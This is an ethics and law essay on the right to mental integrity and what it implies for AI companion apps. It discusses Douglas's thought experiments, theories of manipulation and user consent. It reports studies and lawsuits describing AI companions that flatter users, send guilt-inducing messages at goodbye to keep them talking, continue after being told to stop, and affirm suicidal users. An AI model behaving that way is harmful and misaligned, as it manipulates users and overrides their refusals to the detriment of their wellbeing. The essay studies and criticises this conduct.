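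Both replies matter for companies that make chatbots. A company may not be able to predict how its product will affect a particular user, and users can usually close the app. If Douglas is right about Lucien, neither fact is enough to show that the company has respected its users' minds. But closing an app differs from locking a door, because people who open a companion app have usually chosen to talk to it.

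Douglas is more sympathetic to a right against *bypassing influence*, meaning influence that works without engaging a person's autonomous or rational thought. Purely physical interference always bypasses such thought, so anyone who accepts this broader right must also accept Douglas's narrower right against purely physical interference.

Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby and Peter Ubel object that a right to mental integrity is unnecessary, because more familiar rights and wrongs already cover the cases it is meant to address. They also object that the right would demand too much, because we are generally free to influence and interpret other people's minds. Aas responds to them in *In defence of mental integrity*.

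Douglas's cases answer the first objection well, at least in theory, because they remove the familiar wrongs one at a time and something wrong still seems to remain. Real products are rarely free of those familiar wrongs. If a companion app lied to lonely users to keep them subscribed, we could condemn it for deception and exploitation without mentioning mental integrity. The right would matter more if a company changed its users' moods without lying to them or harming them.

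Douglas gives reasons for not relying on manipulation, the most obvious familiar concept. It has no agreed definition and may be too mixed a category for a single right to cover. On some influential accounts, you manipulate people only if you cause them to have a false, irrational or otherwise faulty mental state. A neuroscientist who secretly adjusted your beliefs without causing any such fault would not be manipulating you on these accounts, but would clearly be interfering with your mind.

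### Is a diary or a phone part of the mind?

A right over the mind also depends on where the mind ends. The philosophers Clark and Chalmers, whose example Tesink and colleagues discuss, imagine a man called Otto who has dementia and writes whatever he needs to remember in a notebook. When Otto wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address in the notebook, whereas a woman called Inga remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because it does the same job for him as Inga's neurons do for her, a view called the *extended mind thesis*.

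Tesink and colleagues, who include Douglas, work out what would follow from the extended mind thesis, without defending it. If it is true, tearing the page with the museum's address out of Otto's notebook could infringe his mental integrity, just as chemically altering Inga's memory would infringe hers. Tampering with someone's phone could also infringe their mental integrity, and brain devices would not be a uniquely serious threat.

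In the 2024 article, Douglas considers the objection that if rearranging the books someone often consults infringes the same right as altering their brain, perhaps there is no such right. Douglas would rather accept that people wrong us when they interfere with our diaries and phones than give up the right. For those who can't accept this, Douglas suggests limiting the right to the parts of the mind that are not in external objects. This limit is consistent with the extended mind thesis, which is about where minds end and leaves open how much of the mind is morally protected.

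The second reply seems better to me, because it lets us judge Lucien's case without first settling a dispute in metaphysics. But it has a drawback for Otto, who depends on his notebook as much as Inga depends on her memory. We would have to object to tearing out the page on other grounds, such as the harm it does him or his ownership of the notebook.

Under the extended mind thesis, the right could also protect a device. Tesink and colleagues describe Patient R, whose brain implant warned her of epileptic seizures and seemed to give her new abilities. After several years the manufacturer, which was short of money, made her have it removed, and the emotional harm lasted for years. On the usual view of the mind, the removal might infringe her mental integrity because of the anguish it caused. The extended view treats the implant as part of her mind, so removing it might be an infringement regardless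 of the anguish.

An AI companion that stores years of confidences is a little like Otto's notebook. If it were part of the user's mind, a company that shut it down could infringe the user's mental integrity even if the user felt no grief. The comparison is imperfect because the notebook contains what Otto wrote, while a companion produces its own replies, which the user may not expect or agree with. The extended mind thesis would also be an awkward basis for objecting to those replies, because if the companion were part of the user's mind, its flattery would look less like outside interference and more like the user's own thinking.

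### Why would we have such a right?

Douglas's cases are supposed to show that we have the right, but they do not explain why we have it. One explanation is that people own themselves, and therefore their minds, and that this ownership gives them a right against interference. Bublitz and Merkel base a right to mental self-determination on self-ownership. In *Protecting Minds* (2026), Douglas adds a self-ownership argument to his argument from cases.

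Self-ownership makes good sense of Lucien's case. If a stranger repaints your house without asking, you can object even if you like the new colour. But self-ownership is less helpful for deciding what counts as interference. Owning a garden gives you a right against people who walk into it, but not against a neighbour whose roses change how it smells. We would still have to decide whether sending someone chatbot messages is more like walking into their garden or growing roses next door.

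Douglas and Forsberg (2021), in *Three Rationales for a Legal Right to Mental Integrity*, offer three reasons why the law should protect the mind. The first comes from intuitions about cases. The second is consistency, since a legal system that recognises a right over the body needs a good reason to deny a similar right over the mind. The third is that new technology has made the right necessary.

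The argument from consistency is strong where interference with a mind resembles interference with a body, as when someone attaches electrodes to Lucien. It is weaker for conversation, because people can avoid touching strangers on most days but can hardly speak to anyone without affecting that person's mind. The argument from technology does not depend on comparing minds with bodies, and it could apply to chatbots as well as brain devices if chatbots turned out to be a new and powerful way of changing people's minds.

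Andrea Lavazza, who has defended the right with Giorgi, puts more emphasis on a person's ability to think and act. In an article with Inglese, which Tesink and colleagues quote, Lavazza defines mental integrity as the ability to form thoughts, judgments and intentions, and to make and carry out plans, without direct interference from neurotechnology. This definition explains why using a device to alter someone's plans would be wrong. But it seems not to cover *Dream Modulation*, in which Lucien makes no plans or judgments, and it excludes an ordinary chatbot because it mentions only neurotechnology.

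In *Mental integrity, autonomy, and fundamental interests*, Zuk (2024) objects that accounts based on autonomy cannot explain the mental integrity of people who are not autonomous. A very young child cannot direct their own life, but it would be strange to conclude that nobody could wrongfully interfere with the child's mind. Zuk therefore grounds mental integrity in the simpler capacities for affect (feelings), cognition and volition. Each capacity gives people fundamental interests that deserve protection, even if it is not developed enough for autonomy.

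Zuk's account fits affective systems well because it treats feelings as worth protecting in themselves, whether or not they affect a person's decisions. But the account is based on interests, which makes pleasant interference harder for it to explain. The interference seems to serve Lucien's interest in feeling better, so Zuk would have to identify another interest that it sets back, perhaps an interest in having feelings that nobody else has tampered with.

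*A healthcare approach to mental integrity* faces the same difficulty. It bases mental integrity on a broad idea of mental health, which supports both a positive right to interventions that restore and sustain mental function and a negative right against interventions that undermine it. The positive right could count in favour of a companion that helped a depressed user. But you improve Lucien's mood, so the negative right does not explain how you wrong him unless the current also does some damage.

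The basis of the right therefore affects how we judge a company that secretly tunes its chatbot to make users happier. If the right rests on self-ownership, users have a reason to complain even if the tuning only benefits them, but if it rests on health, they have one only if the tuning undermines their mental functioning.

### From electrodes to sounds and words

The most secure part of Douglas's argument concerns purely physical means of interfering with a mind. It does not cover a chatbot's messages, because reading and understanding them are mental processes. But Douglas also gives a case to show that other means can interfere with a mind.

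In *Buzzing Sound*, Lucien again has gloomy, drug-induced dreams. Instead of using electrodes, you play a sound while he sleeps, like the buzzing of a lamp that was on when he recently received good news. He subconsciously associates the sound with the news, and some of the euphoria returns in his dream. Association is a mental process, so the sound does not work by purely physical means. Douglas still finds it plausible that you interfere with Lucien's mind and do him at least some of the same wrong as in *Dream Modulation*.

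If so, influence through the senses can infringe the right. Counting every influence that bypasses reasoning as interference would cover *Buzzing Sound*, but it would make the right too broad. Suppose your perfume makes your date feel attracted to you. It seems to bypass reasoning too, and its effect may be far from trivial, but hardly anyone would think you had wronged your date.

It is also unclear what it takes to engage someone's reason, and the 2024 article leaves this open. You might have to state a reason outright, or frowning at a bad suggestion might be enough. The other person might have to recognise the reason explicitly, or merely respond in a way that tracks it.

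According to the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *New open access book 'Protecting Minds'* (2026), Douglas now holds that the right covers actions that significantly alter our mental states through processes that don't respond to reasons for or against the change. Examples include subliminal images and loot boxes, which are randomised rewards in computer games. A loot box can make people want to keep playing without giving them a good reason to. In the Institute's *New Book*, Douglas says only that the two examples "likely" fall within the right.

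*The Right to Mental Autonomy* takes a stricter view. It argues for a right to form attitudes in light of reasons, so the only fully permissible way to influence someone's thinking is to try to engage their rational faculties. This would rule out advertising and nudging that give no reasons, and perhaps the perfume too.

Douglas's version allows more everyday influence because it covers only significant changes. *Thomas Douglas's "Protecting Minds"* (Douglas 2026) suggests that whether a change is significant may depend on how important the altered mental state is. A belief can be important because many others depend on it, and an attachment to a friend who died long ago can be important simply because you consider it so.

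Douglas is unsure whether knock-on effects count. Suppose someone slips a mood-boosting drug into your coffee, and over the next few days your better mood leads you to develop a passion for model trains. The wrong might depend only on how important your gloom was, or also on how important your new passion is. This question matters for AI companions because their effects can build up over months. Cheering someone up for one evening may be a minor change, but if the person gradually loses interest in their friends as a result, the whole effect is much more serious.

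Even with a clear answer about significance, a companion's words would be hard to classify. Suppose a user cancels dinner with a friend, and the companion replies that it is happy to have the evening together. The user understands the message and can ask whether it is a reason to stay home, but the message also feels good. If the companion sends a similar message every time the user cancels, it may train the user to stay home, much as a loot box trains a player to keep playing. Douglas's criterion could count the training as interference and the understanding as ordinary influence, but the same message leads to both, so a regulator would have to find out which one changed the user's mind.

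## Where does ordinary influence end and interference begin?

Imagine someone who writes songs in the evenings and sings each new one to an AI companion, which always tells her it is wonderful. She has noticed that it praises even the songs she dislikes, so she doesn't take its opinion seriously. The praise still cheers her up, and most nights she goes back for more.

Friends flatter each other like this all the time, and hardly anyone would call it interference. An AI system differs from a friend in that the company that built it earns money from the user's visits. A standard based on mental integrity has to settle whether that difference matters, and the law gives little help. Bublitz, whom Ligthart quotes, says the "key challenge" for the right to mental integrity is distinguishing permissible everyday influence from impermissible influence, and that lawyers have not yet established criteria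 for doing so.

Ligthart compares three views of which acts infringe the right to mental integrity. On the *Mental Control View*, people have a right to control what happens in their own minds. The *Direct Harmful Interference View* covers only influence that reaches the brain directly and causes harm. The *Significant Mental Interference View* covers any non-consensual influence with serious enough effects on the mind. Ligthart tentatively favours the third, mainly because it fits best with existing human rights law.

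### Control over one's own mind

Defining the right to mental integrity in terms of control is appealing, and official bodies do so. The UN Human Rights Council's advisory committee, for example, has warned that neurotechnologies could endanger people's "autonomous control over their body and mind".

Ligthart objects that control, like self-ownership, may explain why people have a right to mental integrity without identifying which acts infringe it. Zohny, Lyreskog and colleagues argue in *The Mystery of Mental Integrity* (2023) that complete control is impossible even in principle, because to select a thought you would have to know its content before you had it.

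To explain the more modest kind of control, freedom from other people's interference, they compare the mind to a factory. The owner may not control each item the factory makes, but she does choose the raw materials. She would lose something important if outsiders started choosing the materials or tampering with the products.

Most minds get much of their material from other people. Parents teach children how to behave, and a single book can change what a person cares about. Zohny and colleagues conclude that a mind free of other people's influence is neither possible nor desirable. The Mental Control View was supposed to explain which influences take control away, but it therefore needs a further account to do so.

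### Are words easier to resist than electrodes?

The Direct Harmful Interference View comes from Ienca and Andorno's conditions for a threat to mental integrity. Under this view, the songwriter's companion would not be such a threat, because it works through words.

Bublitz and Merkel give the best argument for drawing the line there. People can think about what they see and hear, question it and decide what to make of it. They have less control over things they perceive without noticing, such as subliminal images, and least over a drug or an electric current. The songwriter remembers that the companion praises everything and discounts its praise, which she could not do with an electric current.

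Ligthart reports two critics of this argument. Levy holds that influence through the senses also often bypasses people's psychological capacities, and that it causes far more injustice, harm and inequality than direct influence. Ryberg, who draws on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, accepts that people can sometimes control such influence but thinks they quite often can't. The songwriter's case fits both sides of the dispute, because she discounts the companion's opinion but its praise lifts her mood anyway.

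In *Neural and Environmental Modulation of Motivation*, Douglas tests the distinction with two imaginary prisons. In *Calming Spray*, the superintendent releases a visible, scentless spray into the corridors, which changes the prisoners' brain activity and reduces their extreme aggressive impulses. In *Calming Walls*, the superintendent paints the corridors a soothing green, which has the same effect. Both superintendents announce their plans in advance, and neither method has health risks or other significant mental effects. Douglas expects most people to object to the spray, and finds the paint innocuous.

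One difference is that the spray enters the prisoners' bodies. To test whether this explains the objection, Douglas adds *Antiviral Spray*, which prisoners also inhale. It makes them less infectious and doesn't affect their minds. Most people would probably object to it less than to *Calming Spray*, though it is just as physically invasive. The mental effect therefore seems to explain part of the objection, but the green paint has the same effect.

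The paint also does not appeal to the prisoners' reason. Douglas assumes that its colour calms them through a subconscious mechanism, without giving them any reason to be calm.

Douglas doubts that the paint is more transparent than the spray or easier to resist. The prisoners can see both, but the process by which each calms them is hidden. They cannot look at a green wall and decide not to see green. To escape the colour they would have to keep their eyes shut for long periods, much as they would have to wear a gas mask all day to escape the spray.

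Merkel has suggested to Douglas another explanation, that the colour of the walls is the superintendent's business but the chemistry of the prisoners' brains is not. Douglas replies that this may simply be an objection to interfering with people's bodies. If it is an objection to interfering with their minds, he says, Merkel must explain why it is wrong to change a mind by altering brain chemistry, and that explanation would make it unnecessary to ask whose business it is.

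This leaves three options, and Douglas finds all of them awkward. We could accept that the spray's mental effects are no great problem, start worrying about green walls and many other nudges, or insist that there is a moral difference even though nobody can explain it.

The prison cases are a good reason to reject the rule that influence is acceptable if people can perceive it. But unlike paint on a wall, a companion's messages have a meaning that users can assess. Users therefore have more room to resist what a companion tells them than prisoners have to resist the paint, though they may have no more room to resist the companion's warm tone.

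### The chance to evaluate

Zohny and colleagues place the line where an influence bypasses your reasoning, rather than where it bypasses your senses. They compare three ways someone might try to convince you that the Earth is flat. The person could argue with you aloud. The same words could reach you through stimulation of your auditory cortex, the part of the brain that processes sound. Or a device could stimulate your brain so that you believed the claim without ever considering it. You are as free to reject the argument in the second case as in the first, but in the third you have no chance to evaluate the belief before you hold it.

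Researchers have already built something like the second case. In an experiment by Jiang and colleagues, which Zohny and colleagues describe, three people played a game similar to Tetris together. Two of them used brain stimulation to tell the third whether to rotate a block. The stimulation made that player see a flash of light. Some of the signals were deliberately false, so the third player had to judge whether to trust them. The influence was direct, but the player could still reason about it.

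Zohny and colleagues add a second condition. To threaten mental integrity, an influence that bypasses reasoning must also reliably make people feel alienated from their own mental states, as some patients with Parkinson's disease reportedly do during deep brain stimulation. Without this condition, they argue, mental integrity would be just another name for autonomy. Consent makes no difference on this account. A patient who gladly accepts some alienation in return for relief from symptoms has still lost some mental integrity.

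This condition makes the account a poor fit for AI companions. If a companion gradually made the songwriter contemptuous of her friends, and she felt entirely comfortable with her contempt, then on this account the companion would not threaten her mental integrity. Yet people find it harder to notice and undo an influence they have adopted as their own, which seems to make it more worrying.

### Why the law already covers words

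Human rights law already covers some indirect interference, even though philosophers haven't settled the dispute about directness. Ligthart points out that threats of violence can infringe Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights if they cause well-founded fear, and so can harassment of a person's close relatives. Defamation can too, because the right protects reputation as well as psychological integrity. A threat can ruin someone's sense of safety because they understand it, so it would make little sense to exempt threats just because they reach the mind through the senses.

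The leading commentary on the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights mentions even intentional "trivial insults" by officials as possible infringements. The directness condition would remove this protection and hold mental integrity to a different standard from freedom of thought, which covers indoctrination.

Ligthart's legal argument against the directness condition is very strong, but it shows only that words can infringe the right. It doesn't show that an AI companion's compliments do, because they have little in common with a threat of violence.

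### The problem with requiring harm

The harm condition, the other half of the Direct Harmful Interference View, is too broad in some cases and too narrow in others. Zohny and colleagues imagine that someone you love sincerely tells you that you are a disappointment. The words could devastate you, but you have no right to protection from hearing them. News reports and films can also leave people worse off, and a right against every harmful influence would require us to live in complete isolation.

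But the harm condition would exclude secretly improving someone's mood with an electric current, as in Douglas's first case about Lucien. Ligthart notes that some people consider this a paradigm case of infringement. Existing law also doesn't seem to require harm to mental health, since an attack on someone's reputation can be enough.

Regulators who apply the harm condition are also likely to misjudge companions. A more honest companion that told the songwriter her latest song was dull would probably hurt her more that evening than the flattering one ever had. Regulators who looked only for psychological harm might conclude that the honest companion was the one interfering with her mind.

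### How much influence is significant?

The Significant Mental Interference View drops both conditions and relies on a threshold instead. Douglas and Forsberg (2021), whom Ligthart quotes, compare it with a threshold for bodily interference. If you wave your hand near someone's arm and make the hairs on it quiver, the effect is too slight to infringe their right to bodily integrity.

Bublitz proposes that the right should cover substantive changes to a person's mental functioning, capacities or important mental states, including "improvements" made without consent, such as compulsory cognitive enhancement. This would help to fill the gap the European Court has left about pleasant effects. But Bublitz also defines interference as affecting the mind *detrimentally*, which is consistent with the proposal only if imposing an improvement on someone can itself be a detriment.

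Douglas measures an interference partly by the importance of the mental state it alters, and compares it to a breach of privacy, which may be worse if the information is more sensitive. If a year of the companion's praise persuaded the songwriter, against her better judgment, that she was talented enough to leave her job, it would have changed a belief on which much of her life depended. This could happen without any single message being significant. A regulator who read one evening's transcript would find nothing wrong, so the threshold is useful for companions only if someone looks at their effects over months.

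One objection is that "significant" is vague. Ligthart replies that human rights law has many open terms. The European Court says that "private life" has no exhaustive definition, and the UN Human Rights Committee sees no need to list the acts that count as torture or degrading treatment. Open terms also let protection develop. The threshold for ill-treatment has fallen over time, so the term now covers some treatment that the Convention's drafters would not have had in mind.

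This is a good answer for judges, who decide after the event with the facts in front of them. It helps a company's designers much less, because they have to decide in advance and have very little case law about minds to consult. Courts made "private life" a workable term through decades of rulings, but they have hardly begun to rule on "significant mental interference".

The threshold might also cover too much. News, advertising, education and arguments with one's family can all affect people deeply. Ligthart has three replies:

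- Human rights generally bind states, so they don't usually apply to what private people do to each other.
- People consent, at least implicitly, to much everyday influence, for instance when they choose to read the news or walk into a crowded pub.
- A qualified right can safely have a very wide scope, because it permits justified infringements. A German constitutional right even covers feeding pigeons in the park and riding in the woods.

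The reply that the standard applies only to states is least useful for AI companions. Private companies make most of them, so the reply would avoid overreach by exempting nearly every product in question. If the standard is to apply to companies, consent and justification have to limit its scope, and it is hard to say whether opening an app counts as consent to what follows.

A critic could still object that judges would have too much discretion, since they would decide both whether an interference was significant and whether it was justified. Ligthart answers that absolute rights, such as freedom from torture, already leave judges less discretion in the most serious cases. In other cases, judges need guidance on what makes an infringement harder to justify.

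### What makes an infringement harder to justify?

Directness and harm are more useful here because they can be treated as matters of degree. Inserting a needle without consent infringes bodily integrity less severely than performing surgery without consent, so weaker reasons can justify it. Ligthart applies the same principle to the mind. If the right to mental integrity mainly protects people's autonomy over their mental lives, an influence that leaves them less control is a more severe infringement and needs a stronger justification. An influence that causes anxiety, memory loss or depressive feelings also needs a stronger justification.

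We can ask how good a chance the user had to notice an influence, question it and ignore it. This test keeps what is most plausible in Bublitz and Merkel's argument without exempting everything that works through words. An AI companion that states a checkable fact leaves its user a lot of control, while one that keeps adjusting its tone from minute to minute, based on what has kept that user talking before, leaves less.

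Intention is more controversial. As Ligthart explains, Birks and Buyx compare prison with a treatment that reduces aggression. Prison may damage an offender's mind as much as the treatment does, but the state intends the treatment's mental effects and merely foresees those of prison. If intended harm is harder to justify than foreseen harm, the treatment is more objectionable in that respect. Shaw similarly suggests that damage to mental integrity falls on a spectrum from side effect to intended effect, and that an intervention is harder to justify the closer its damage is to being intended.

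Ligthart is wary of using intent to decide what counts as interference. A state can usually justify an infringement only by showing that it pursued a legitimate aim, so justified infringements normally have to be intentional. And if the right to mental integrity covered only intended effects, it would not protect psychiatric patients from depression caused by drugs they had to take to reduce their sex drive.

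Requiring intention would also make it too easy for companies that make AI companions to avoid responsibility. A company can make users dependent without meaning to, by keeping whichever version brings them back most often. If only intended effects counted, the company would benefit from not finding out why users returned. It makes more sense to hold companies responsible for effects they could have foreseen, and to treat a deliberate plan as an aggravating factor.

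### Three accounts of manipulation

We could ask whether the companion manipulates the songwriter instead of whether it interferes with her mind. Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, and three of their accounts treat her case differently.

According to *Enslaving Minds* (Ligthart, 2025), Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum hold that manipulation has one necessary condition, a hidden influence on someone's decision-making. The songwriter recognises the flattery, so on this account it does not manipulate her.

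A user may know that her AI companion flatters everyone without knowing that the company chose this amount of praise because it made users renew their subscriptions. If influence must be hidden to count as interference, the verdict depends on whether the words, the purpose or the technique has to be hidden. This test would also make it too easy for a company to avoid the charge of interference. It could tell users truthfully that the companion praises them to keep them subscribed, and some would still find it just as hard to leave.

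The philosopher Robert Noggle treats manipulation as a kind of trickery. Roughly, a manipulator tries to give someone a mental state that is faulty by the manipulator's own standards, such as a false belief or an emotion that doesn't suit the situation. If the company wanted the songwriter to believe her songs were wonderful, it tried to trick her and failed. If it only wanted her to enjoy the compliment, the fault is hard to identify, since people often enjoy applause they know is merely polite.

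Noggle's account works well for human flatterers because they usually have some idea of what they want the other person to think. It is harder to apply to a chatbot, which may have learned to flatter because users rated flattering replies highly, without anyone at the company deciding that it should.

The philosopher Michael Klenk defines manipulation as a kind of carelessness, in which the manipulator wants to produce some effect in a person and doesn't care whether the method reveals reasons to that person. The influence need not be secret or lead to any mistake. Suppose a company's AI system praises a songwriter's work. If the company keeps the praise because it brings users back, and would keep it however bad their songs were, then on this view it manipulates the songwriter even if she knows the praise is insincere.

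Carelessness fits companies better than secrecy or trickery does. A company can be careless without planning to deceive anyone, and investigators could look for evidence in what it measured when it chose between versions of its product. If it tracked how long users stayed and never checked whether the praise was accurate, that would be evidence of carelessness. But Klenk's account also covers a shop that plays slow music so that customers linger. Most people would not want a regulator to intervene there, so the account needs something like a threshold of significance too.

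Klenk's test for carelessness is the influencer's attitude, whereas Douglas's test for mental interference is whether the process that changes a person's mind is sensitive to reasons. Suppose a careless company praises a song that happens to be good, and the songwriter weighs the praise sensibly. Klenk's account would still count this as manipulation, even though her mind changed in response to reasons. Now suppose a conscientious company designs a companion to give only honest advice, but a lonely user follows it purely because of the soothing voice. The process would bypass the user's reasoning even though the company was not careless.

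### Exploitation and freedom of thought

Several legal scholars want to use manipulation to define what the right to freedom of thought prohibits. Ligthart thinks this is a mistake, mainly because lawyers usually treat that right as absolute. Philosophers generally think manipulation is sometimes justifiable, and a right that allows no exceptions cannot sensibly prohibit something that is sometimes justified. Manipulation is also too narrow a concept, because someone can force a person to change their thoughts, or alter those thoughts with a drug, without manipulating anyone.

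Keese and Leiser try to solve the first problem by limiting the right to the most serious manipulation online. Ligthart lists their four factors:

- how far the practice is concealed
- how vulnerable the person is, and how unequal the two sides are in power and information
- how important the targeted thoughts are, or how close the targeted mental processes are to the core of the person's autonomy
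- how often the practice occurs and how long it lasts.

The songwriter's case is mixed on these factors. The flattery is open and at first concerns only her songs, but it happens most nights, and the company may know much more about her than she knows about the company.

Ligthart proposes looking at *exploitation* instead, because international law already absolutely prohibits its gravest forms, slavery and servitude. The legal scholar Marija Jovanovic argues that exploitation this grave has three features. The exploiter abuses a person's vulnerability, makes an excessive gain at that person's expense, and does so over a period of time. Ligthart explores whether the same features could identify influences on the mind that freedom of thought should prohibit.

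An online game could be a clear case of interference if it was so addictive that it damaged its players' mental health and finances while making large profits. By contrast, Ligthart considers technology that uses people's cognitive weaknesses to help them stop smoking. It may deprive smokers of a pleasure, but that loss is arguably proportionate to the public health benefit.

Ligthart acknowledges problems with this approach. A single dose of a drug that made someone fall in love would surely infringe freedom of thought, so perhaps long duration should only make an infringement worse. Asking whether a gain is excessive is also odd, because it means weighing the company's benefits against the user's losses, and an absolute right is not supposed to involve weighing interests. The European Court applies the absolute right only to views with a certain level of "cogency, seriousness, cohesion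 and importance". A political conviction can meet that standard, but a good mood after a compliment almost certainly can't, so mental integrity would still have to cover most of what companions do to people's feelings.

When states drafted the Covenant's ban on servitude, they rejected a proposal to limit it to "involuntary" servitude because they thought nobody should be able to sign themselves into bondage. If freedom of thought worked the same way, the most practical consequence would be that users' consent would be no defense for a company that seriously exploited their minds. Ligthart contrasts this with the usual view that free and informed consent can justify interference with a person's autonomy.

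A rule that overrides adults' consent limits their cognitive liberty, so it should apply only in extreme cases. The songwriter pays a modest fee for something that cheers her up, and she knows the praise is empty, so her situation is nothing like servitude. But the company would be at fault if it worked out that she was lonely, charged her more whenever she sounded low, and continued until she was spending her rent money on it, even if she still knew the praise was empty.

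## Does choosing an AI companion amount to consenting to its influence?

The songwriter chose to download her AI companion and can delete it at any time, which seems to weaken any complaint she might have about its effect on her. Mental integrity is a right against interference without consent, so a person who agrees to an influence waives the right against that influence, much as a patient who agrees to an operation waives the right not to be cut by the surgeon.

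Ligthart argued, using the examples of newspapers and crowded pubs, that people can waive the right implicitly through their choices, but only for influences they are aware of. *Persuasive technologies and the right to mental liberty* adds that outside pressure to use a technology can make consent to it doubtful.

Opening an app every night is something people do knowingly. It is less clear that they know what they are agreeing to.

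### What users know when they sign up

Pub customers know that the pub wants to sell drinks, and roughly how it tries to. Users of an AI companion know that a company makes it to earn money, but they usually don't know which behaviour the company rewarded when training and testing it. If the company chose the version that people found hardest to leave, users who agreed only to companionship were also being influenced to keep using it.

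Users may also credit chatbots with more autonomy and feeling than the systems have, as *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) warns. Someone who does this could mistake a design decision for affection. Radsch (2026) complains in *The Battle for Cognitive Liberty in the Age of Corporate AI* that the makers owe users no duty of loyalty.

Gradual change is a harder problem, because even perfect disclosure would not help much. Zhao and Lin (2026), in *Consent in flux*, discuss the same difficulty with brain implants. A patient can understand every risk on the form and still not know what living with the implant is like until they have lived with it. Zhao and Lin conclude that the patient's consent cannot settle every later question, not that it was invalid, and they recommend asking again at intervals.

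That seems right for companions too. Nobody can foresee how university or marriage will change them, and if unforeseen change cancelled consent, nobody could consent to anything important. But someone who wanted a little company has not agreed to give up most of their time with friends over the following year. The company behind the app could ask users every few months whether this is still what they want, and show them how their use has changed. It should ask in its own name rather than through the companion, because a companion that has just told a user how much it enjoys their evenings together could influence the answer.

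### Whether users can stop

Consent means little if people cannot take it back. In the interviews for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users described companions that claimed to need them, called the relationship irreplaceable and made their love conditional on the user's investment. One woman's companion kept asking her to reassure him that she loved him. When another participant complained of being tired of studying, the companion turned the conversation to its own needs. Users found this unnatural but could still end up comforting the program.

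Refusals do not always work. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a paper on teenagers' overreliance on AI companions, describes a user who told the system to stop and got the reply that it would continue. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) found that messages timed to a user's goodbye kept people talking after they had meant to leave. Human friendships cool when somebody moves away or has a baby, but there is less to end a relationship with an AI companion. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) lists this absence of natural endpoints among the traits that could harm users.

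Interviews can show how leaving becomes hard, but not how many people find it hard. A user who feels guilty about leaving may still be able to leave, so the guilt weakens consent without necessarily removing it. Someone who stays because the designers made them feel guilty about leaving has consented less fully than someone who stays because the conversation is good.

### The comparison with tobacco

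When users sue over harm to their mental health, a company can reply that they knew what the service was and used it voluntarily. This defence, called *voluntary assumption of risk*, has a long history in disputes about addictive products such as tobacco. In the MediaLaws essay, Mantelero calls it a fallacy, because people use something voluntarily only if their choice is free from the influence of factors that affect their self-determination, such as addictive design.

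Mantelero is right about cases of real addiction. A company cannot create a craving and then cite the resulting use as evidence of consent. But the condition that self-determination be unaffected is too strict as it stands. Loneliness and habit affect it too, so we would have to say that lonely people never choose their companions freely.

People also often rely on a companion without losing control over their use of it. Someone may rely on an evening chat as they rely on a walk or a sister's phone call, feel rotten without it, and still give it up when they have a reason to. *A Responsive Present* suggests a useful sign that reliance has gone further: how much else in the person's life has become secondary to the companion, which hours of use measure poorly. How many users reach this point is an empirical question. Until they do, the company can fairly say that they chose to use the companion.

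The company behind an AI companion can argue more convincingly that users consented to its influence if it was open about the risk. An adult who starts smoking knowing that nicotine is addictive has arguably accepted the risk of addiction along with the pleasure. If the manufacturer had hidden what it knew, the smoker would have accepted much less.

### The user's own claim to cognitive liberty

A user might object that how they use their own mind and time is their choice. Cognitive liberty, which an early definition quoted by Ienca describes as "the right and freedom to control one's own consciousness", supports this objection. *A Latin American perspective on neurodiplomacy* would add a positive claim to equal access to neurotechnologies, provided that they are ethical. If people have this freedom when it comes to electrodes, it would be odd to deny it to them when it comes to conversation.

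In the United States, the claim appears as a free speech argument. A CAFE essay on lawsuits against Character.AI, an app for chatting with fictional characters, describes a brief by the law professors Volokh and Bambauer. They argue that the First Amendment protects chatbots because it protects users' right to receive information and to use tools to create it. The essay replies that this right presupposes a mind able to weigh what it receives. But it concedes that letting officials decide which AI conversations deserve protection would give them a powerful means of censorship.

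Radsch appeals to the same right, cognitive liberty, to argue for regulation. She wants laws that prohibit cognitive manipulation and require AI agents to act in their users' best interests. A user who wants to keep a companion and a campaigner who wants to restrain its maker can therefore both appeal to cognitive liberty, so we need further grounds to decide between them.

Regulators who treat a user's consent to an AI companion as defective can be accused of *paternalism*, which means overriding people's choices for their own good. If they tell a lonely adult that they didn't validly consent to the companion that comforts them, they are claiming to know that adult's mind better than the adult does. This accusation is especially awkward for defenders of mental integrity, who set out to protect minds from outsiders.

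The best reply is that most sensible rules would restrict the company without limiting the user's choices. If a rule stopped companions from sending guilt-inducing messages when users say goodbye, users could still talk to them all night. Rules can also give users more control. *What Should We Do With People Who Cannot or Do Not Want* describes a Chilean bill that would guarantee users of neurotechnology information about side effects and the right to control any device connected to their brain. Adults who want to role-play with a jealous partner could choose to switch that behavior on.

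A duty to act in users' best interests is more paternalistic than it sounds, because someone at the company has to decide what those interests are. According to Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), the head of ChatGPT confirmed in September 2025 that the service could switch models during a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had selected. Switching might protect someone in danger, but someone who was only sad about a dead dog could also find a different model answering. Notifying adults who show no sign of danger, and letting them switch back, would better respect their choice.

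### Minors and people in crisis

Paternalism is a weak objection when the users are children, since adults have to make many decisions for them. According to CAFE, at least three families have sued Character.AI after two teenagers died by suicide and a third attempted it. The families blame what they call a dangerous product. In the first case, the company compares its chatbots' output to novels and video games, and points to the boy's earlier mental health problems among other causes.

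The company cannot rely on the children's consent, whoever is right about causation. A thirteen-year-old cannot validly waive a right over her own mind to use a product whose purpose she doesn't understand. A parent could agree for her, but the parent sees even less of the conversations than she does. Adolescents are also still learning what to expect from other people, and *A Responsive Present* warns that a companion that continues after a clear refusal may teach them that consent is negotiable.

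Taking a companion away from a child who is already attached to it also needs care. The third teenager attempted suicide after her mother had blocked the app, and wrote that the bots "made me feel loved". One case cannot show that the blocking caused the attempt, but it is a reason to plan the ending with the child and have someone ready to support them. Apart from any legal age rules, OpenAI (2026) reports that in most markets ChatGPT now predicts which users are under eighteen.

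Adults in crisis are in a different position because they keep their rights even if they temporarily lose some judgment. OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026) mentions eight lawsuits over GPT-4o, a model that ran ChatGPT until 2025. The plaintiffs allege that its overly affirming replies contributed to suicides and mental health crises. If the allegations are true, the users' earlier choice of a warm and agreeable chatbot is no defence, because wanting agreement in everyday conversation does not amount to consenting to have suicidal thoughts affirmed.

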